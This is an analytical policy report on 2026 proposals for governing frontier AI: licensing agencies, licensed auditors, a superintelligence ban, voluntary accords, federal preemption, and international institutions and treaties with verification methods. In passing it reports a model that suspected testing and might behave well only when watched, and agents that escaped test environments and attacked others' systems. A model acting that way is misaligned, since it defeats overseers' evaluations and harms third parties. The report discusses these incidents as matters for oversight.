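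Before release, the agency would evaluate whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Its licence would also set how widely the developer could share the model. The licence might allow the developer to publish the weights of a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers. A later U.S. Senate bill proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

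The cost would depend mainly on how many models the agency reviewed. If nine developers each submitted four models a year, and each review took 20 specialists three months, the agency would need 180 reviewers, at a cost of $72 million a year. The $20 million in Obernolte's bill would pay for about ten reviews.

Supporters value licensing most where a mistake cannot be undone, as when a company publishes a dangerous model's weights. Licensing also addresses the companies' complaint that whichever company pauses first loses, because every developer would face the same wait. Developers would also have a commercial reason to produce good evidence of safety, since they could not sell a model without it.

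Critics doubt that an agency could tell a safe model from a dangerous one. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in most of AISI's runs, and an agency that relied on such tests might license a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Officials would also tend to delay approvals, because the public blames them when an approved model does harm but rarely notices the benefits lost when approval comes late. Large companies can handle the paperwork and the waiting more easily than new ones.

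Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers, because a company may use a model internally for months before applying to release it. The senators' design does not list loss of control among its four dangers. An agency could require a second licence for internal use, but it would then have to supervise research in progress, which is more intrusive than checking a finished product.

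Letting officials stop a model once problems appear would be cheaper than having them review every release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill introduced in response that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models. Officials could still do little about model weights that had already been published.

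### Auditors with a government licence

The main alternative to a licensing agency leaves release decisions to the company and has licensed outsiders check its work. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took this approach in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of their draft Great American AI Act, published seven weeks earlier. That draft required two outside audits a year and set fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

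The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and rules for licensing the auditors. The under secretary would then supervise the auditors and receive incident reports. A company's duties would depend on its size, and the sponsors say that only a handful of companies would face the heaviest ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

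The FRONTIER Act would improve on California's SB 53 by setting a minimum for safety frameworks. According to the summary from Trahan's office, it would also count any loss of control as a critical incident, even if no one is hurt. A large developer whose agents attacked strangers' computers, as AISI's agents did, would probably have to report the attack.

Audits avoid the government's hiring problem because private auditors can pay market wages. Auditors can also examine how a company behaves all year, including how it uses models it never releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a collection of supporters' statements on Capitol Releases. AVERI has an interest in auditing, but it had been more critical of the earlier draft.

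Auditors may come to depend on the companies they check. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, a lucrative client, until Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors of listed companies, and by 2025 the board's budget was about $400 million. The AI industry has far fewer companies to audit, but this example and the FAA's experience with Boeing both suggest that private checks don't remove the need for public spending.

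The bill does little to create a strong supervisor. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the commerce secretary alone would choose the under secretary, without the Senate confirmation required for the department's other under secretaries. The bill never mentions CAISI, which the earlier draft had put in charge. Congress could therefore fund a testing centre under one law and a separate supervisor under another, without stating how the two relate.

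Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the bill drops the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. Employees could report a danger in confidence but would have no new protection against losing their jobs. The bill would also displace the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so if the bill displaced those protections too, employees there would be worse off than they are now.

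Audits suit dangers that build up slowly enough for a company to fix the problems an audit finds. Licensing makes more sense if one release could do irreparable harm. Congress could combine the two by requiring the most capable models to pass an audit before release. The agency would then have much less testing to do itself, but the auditors' independence would matter even more.

### Banning superintelligence

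Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026, proposing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with any of the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

One argument for a ban is that current techniques may not be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI's directors found no reliable evidence that they will be. If the directors are right, a licensing agency would have no sound basis for approving such a system, and an auditor could only confirm that the company had followed procedures that might not work. A ban does not require anyone to judge whether a particular superintelligent system is safe, and it also does well in polls.

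The libertarian magazine *Reason* made the main objection in the title of a November article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. Legislators who want to stop superintelligence before it exists have to ban abilities that come earlier, and those abilities are also useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps defenders as well as attackers. A broad list of traits covers products that people already use, while a narrow one lets developers come very close to the forbidden system without breaking the law.

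The department's own budget would probably be a small part of the cost. A pause would reduce the return on investments that reach about $600 billion in the US in 2026 alone, and it would delay any benefits of the next models. It is uncertain how much a pause would improve safety, because its large benefit in Gan's model is an assumption and depends on safety researchers using the time well. Developers in other countries would not have to stop.

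Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. Such a ban would address the process that worries many researchers most while leaving most products alone. It would also apply to AI development inside companies, which a requirement for approval before release does not cover.

Lawmakers would still have to decide where assistance ends and self-improvement begins. Anthropic says Claude already leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. A ban on any AI contribution would stop much of the industry's ordinary programming, while companies could easily evade a ban on research with no human involved by having someone approve each step without reading it. The ban would also need an exemption for safety research, or it would forbid experiments like those of Chen and colleagues.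 But the same agents that make a model safer could make it more capable, so inspectors would have to examine what the agents were doing and why.

The committee's amendment to Obernolte's bill could help with this. If the testing centre tracked how much AI research runs without people, and companies shared the data, Congress could base a limit on that measure.

### The case for self-regulation

AI companies know their models better than officials do, employ most of the relevant specialists and can change a procedure in days. They also have reason to watch one another, because a disaster at one company would bring lawsuits and harsh rules for all of them. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations for the same reason after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects plants and grades them confidentially, so that managers who run a plant badly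 answer to their peers.

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised strong internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them and a board committee to read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves open whether these steps will later become law. Starting with voluntary steps is reasonable if nobody yet knows which controls work, because a company can drop a useless procedure more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

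The accord is only 308 words long. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (Burke, 2026) reported that the administration had given no details of how companies should carry it out. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Four leading companies have already weakened their pledges to pause, and the accord sets no penalty for doing so again.

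The nuclear example is also weaker than it looks. The operators' institute is backed by the NRC, which can shut down a plant. And most American power companies served separate regions at the time, so a company that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so each has more to lose by slowing down.

### One federal rule in place of state laws

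Supporters of a single federal rule disagree about how strong it should be. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) favours light rules that deal with the main concerns without giving up innovation. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) want decisive action but think Congress should take it, because advanced AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

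State regulators are limited because they cannot see classified intelligence about weapons or foreign attacks, and because a model released in one state is available in all of them. Fifty sets of rules could also force a company to spend money on lawyers that it might have spent on testing. Even a short federal rule could be useful, for example by requiring large developers to report serious incidents to one office within a set time, using one definition of such incidents.

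So far, though, conflicting state laws have imposed little burden. California and New York use the same compute threshold and revenue limit, and a company can meet both reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. Illinois added an audit requirement before Congress had agreed on one, and a single national rule would prevent this kind of experiment. Opponents' greater fear is that Congress will cancel the state laws and replace them with little. Civil society groups, safety advocates and labour groups criticised the Great American AI Act's three-year block on state laws about model development partly for this reason. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

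If state laws lapsed as soon as a federal law passed, developers would have no binding duties until the new office had written its rules and licensed its auditors. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal system was working.

### After the November elections

In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Two months later, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI seemed to have decided few races. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, while those favouring safety rules did well.

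Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. That makes the full ban on superintelligence very unlikely before 2029, even though majorities in both parties supported it in polls. A narrower ban on self-improving AI might attract some Republicans, but it would face the same veto.

The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because it would give Republicans and the industry one national rule and give Democrats audits and incident reports. The elections strengthened the Democrats' bargaining position, so they may demand Senate confirmation for the under secretary, protection for whistleblowers or a narrower block on state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard. Trump's support for self-policing remains the main obstacle, although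 his accord allows for later legislation.

A larger budget for the testing centre is the easiest of these changes. Both parties on the science committee and Trump's science director want it. Congress can provide the money in an ordinary spending law, whether or not Obernolte's bill passes. The senior Democrat who supported the $100 million amendment is in line to lead the committee.

The new majority can use some of its powers without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas. Committees could use them to demand the unpublished text of the voluntary framework for testing new models and any results the testing centre has stopped publishing.

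## Proposals for international AI bodies and treaties

Supporters of international AI bodies want rules that reach both American and Chinese AI companies. Congress can subpoena only the American ones. In September 2026, twenty-two leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president published. Among other things, they asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call governments together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

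The signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Hague Insider noted in *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) that the US and China were missing. None of the 20 countries is home to any of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index. The signatories asked governments only to "explore" the new institution, which is weaker than the call for binding international oversight that Garekar described in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026).

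Most published proposals copy an existing body or type of treaty.

| Model | Function | Who would have to join | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Agree on the science | Most governments | Small, since the climate panel's authors are unpaid |
| CERN | Share research facilities | Any group of countries willing to pay | €30–35 billion over three years for a European version |
| IAEA | Check that countries follow agreed rules | The US, China and the countries that make advanced chips | The IAEA's regular operations cost €436 million a year |
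| Treaty to halt development | Set limits and punish violations | The US and China, then nearly everyone | Mainly the lost benefits of new models |

### A climate panel for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a commission similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to build expert agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The IPCC's scientists review published work rather than doing new research for the panel, and member governments then approve the summary of each report line by line. This process is slow, but governments find it harder to dispute text they have already approved.

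This is the least neglected of the four functions, because the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel already perform most of it. Formal approval by governments would add political weight, but its drawbacks may outweigh that benefit. The IPCC completed its last two full assessments in 2014 and 2023, whereas AISI's tests showed a large jump in AI hacking ability within eight months. Approval also gives each government a chance to soften findings it dislikes. A new commission could publish quick updates without approval, but so could the UN panel.

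### A CERN for AI

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that "CERN for AI" can mean quite different projects. Some versions would provide compute to any large research project or train frontier models for shared benefit. A narrower version would only research how to understand and control AI.

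*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a laboratory of the narrower kind. It would have its own engineers, a large supply of compute and agreements giving it access to leading developers' models. It would not have to belong to governments, since much of the expertise is in companies and charities.

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) give a detailed European design for an institution that would build trustworthy AI. An earlier report from their think tank, then called the International Center for Future Generations, recommended several competing lines of research and a budget of €30–35 billion over three years to pay for competitive computing infrastructure. That is €10–12 billion a year, compared with the little over €1 billion that CERN itself spends. Even this might not be enough to compete at the frontier, since Anthropic alone was spending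 $15.6 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

The European Commission's president has called for a CERN for AI, but the Commission's plans are smaller. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that one of them, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could become the research hub in its own design for a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* calls the Commission's initiatives far too weak and wants a single pan-European centre.

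A European laboratory would have the great practical advantage of needing no agreement from the United States or China. It would also give governments a source of expertise outside the companies. But its supporters want a stronger European AI industry as well as safer AI, and a laboratory that trained frontier models would add another competitor to the race. One that did only safety research would avoid this but would depend on companies for models to study, as AISI does.

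### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Countries declare their material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, helped by seals and cameras. If the figures don't match, the agency asks the country for an explanation and may recount the material or request wider access, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, but *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that its board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or take military action.

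The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 180 member countries and about 2,500 staff. In 2025 it planned a regular operating budget of €435.8 million, out of total planned resources of about €757 million that included €185 million of unfunded work. The regular budget is about six times AISI's planned budget but only half of what the US nuclear regulator requested to oversee one country. The IAEA can be smaller because it leaves the safety of individual plants to national authorities.

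Even this amount is hard to collect. *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026) reported in June that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August and that more than half of its members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an International AI Agency that would supervise national regulators. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would certify that the country's regulations met a common standard. Under a separate agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips, which would give them an incentive to seek certification. The agency could begin with a narrow scope and expand, like the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

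This proposal would provide verification, which no body now performs for advanced AI, and push countries towards common standards. But the US would not qualify for a certificate today, because no federal agency has the power to inspect a developer's models. The offer to China is also unclear. China would value access to advanced chips, but the US tightened its restrictions on them in November 2026 and would have to reverse that policy for the bargain to work.

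### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than people, possibly for decades (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The institute thinks such AI is likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Under the treaty, the US and China would form an executive council, which other powers could join later, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

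The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strictest rules on models and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models. To make the limits enforceable, the treaty would require anyone with the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility.

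Limits on training would not be enough, because better methods achieve the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the treaty's limit, in a little over four years. A single invention can also reduce the amount suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut it by a factor of seven.

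The treaty would therefore also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to carry out these checks but does not settle where forbidden research begins. American legislators who want to ban self-improving AI also have trouble defining what to forbid.

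Countries would enforce the draft treaty with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they would use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. This would supply the enforcement that is missing today, but it would risk conflict between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

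Supporters of a treaty disagree about how strict it should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or ways to verify them. Four of them cap the computation used to train a model. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so the loosest allows a thousand times more computation than the strictest.

### What inspectors could see

New chips are the easiest thing to monitor because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and track it to a data centre.

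Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 78% to an owner but placed only 15% in particular data centres. It looked only for large sites, though, and intelligence agencies could probably find more.

Satellite images and electricity records can reveal the largest data centres because they have conspicuous cooling equipment and use a lot of power. Smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings, and concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as dangerous models come to need fewer chips, the search for hidden data centres will fail before other parts of verification.

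Inspectors can find a data centre without knowing what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence gathering.

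One technical method of verifying compliance resembles an audit of a company's accounts. Suppose inspectors estimate from power readings that 10,000 chips ran throughout a 30-day month, or 300,000 chip-days. The company declares 200,000 for serving customers and 70,000 for an approved training run. Inspectors repeat a small sample of the declared work to confirm that it is genuine, then ask the company to account for the remaining 30,000 chip-days.

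Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods could produce stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues think states will probably be able to evade them until engineers solve many problems, such as how to build devices that both the inspector and the inspected country trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification could become much harder if developers learn to spread a training run across many sites.

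*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that on-site inspectors could also review code and check that a company had tested its models properly. But no instrument measures how dangerous a model is, so inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below the limit and still not know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. They also could not rule out a secret copy, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

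### How well the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium. Both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them and compare the result with a country's records. Countries also had political reasons to accept controls. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the weapons could do, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered countries a bargain for giving them up. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that accepted inspections.

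Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they have no comparable way to measure AI capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an "IAEA for AI" must solve this problem, or it will copy the institution without the knowledge that makes inspections meaningful. Inspection is also harder because private companies own most of the chips, have trade secrets to protect, and can use the same chips for permitted and forbidden work. Unlike the amount of plutonium in a bomb, the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds a year.

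Defenders of the comparison reply that inspectors can count chips instead. Chips are physical objects, few factories can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Counting chips is a good way to monitor training but a weak way to monitor finished models, which need far fewer chips to run. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

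Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, which *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes as a limit of the nuclear comparison. Baker and colleagues argue that agreement can still come quickly after a shock. The Cuban missile crisis led to cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to new duties for every UN member. They are right, but effective inspections might then have to wait for a disaster or a near miss.

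Some critics call the IAEA a failure. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons outside the treaty, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*. The agency stopped all inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026, its director general told the board (IAEA (2026)). Defenders point out that most assessments judge the agency a success at monitoring countries and building agreement on inspections.

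A few failures of the nuclear treaty may be tolerable, because other countries can deter a new nuclear power. Scher and colleagues believe that anyone who builds superintelligence would threaten everyone. If they are right, an AI treaty would have to work better than the nuclear treaty despite having less reliable instruments.

The IAEA also has an easier relationship with the great powers than an AI agency would. It mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five powers keep theirs. An AI agency would have to inspect the US and China, the two countries with the most to hide. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is a closer precedent because it let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's bases. But those inspectors counted missiles, while AI inspectors might see code and methods worth billions of dollars to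 a rival.

### Objections to a treaty

The most influential objection to a halt in Washington is that the US would lose its lead. Scher and colleagues concede that it would, but they estimate that the US could pause alone for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint halt would at least stop both countries. This is reassuring only to the extent that compliance can be verified, since a country that cheated without being caught would gain most when its rivals had stopped.

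A treaty could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues' draft would initially give two governments control over which large training runs and research projects the rest of the world could undertake. National authorities could also use the monitoring of researchers and data centres against their own citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Their reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology will see the monitoring as the more immediate threat. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which would reduce the danger whichever view is right.

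Negotiations may take too long. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency in 1953, the IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Governments can act faster in an emergency. The UN Security Council imposed binding counter-terrorism duties on all countries 17 days after the September 11 attacks in 2001. Governments can also begin with small steps, as Scher and colleagues propose, although each year of delay means more chips to find.

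### What governments wanted in late 2026

Neither the US nor China, the two governments essential to any agreement, has endorsed an inspection agency or a halt. After meeting Xi in September 2026, President Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). He named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. China was warmer about cooperation and called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), but a dialogue does not commit it to inspections.

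At the UN on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. As a compromise, he proposed exploring a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, Garekar reports. Such a treaty would first set out general principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention did, and leave detailed limits for later. He also suggested a body that could set common technical standards, citing the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union. Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework.

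Other public figures support the nuclear model more directly. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, argue that governments should draw on their experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. A candidate for UN secretary-general also called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

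The most concrete step since then came in Paris on 9 November, when governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to check leading models for dangerous abilities and warn one another of serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). If they keep their word, this will do more for incident warning than a new institution that takes years to create. But it is still a pledge, like those companies made in Seoul in 2024.

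Governments can start work on verification without a treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI safety institutes, charities or DARPA could fund the missing verification devices, and that companies could try them in voluntary pilot projects. The US and China could each test the devices in their own data centres before deciding whether to let the other's inspectors in.
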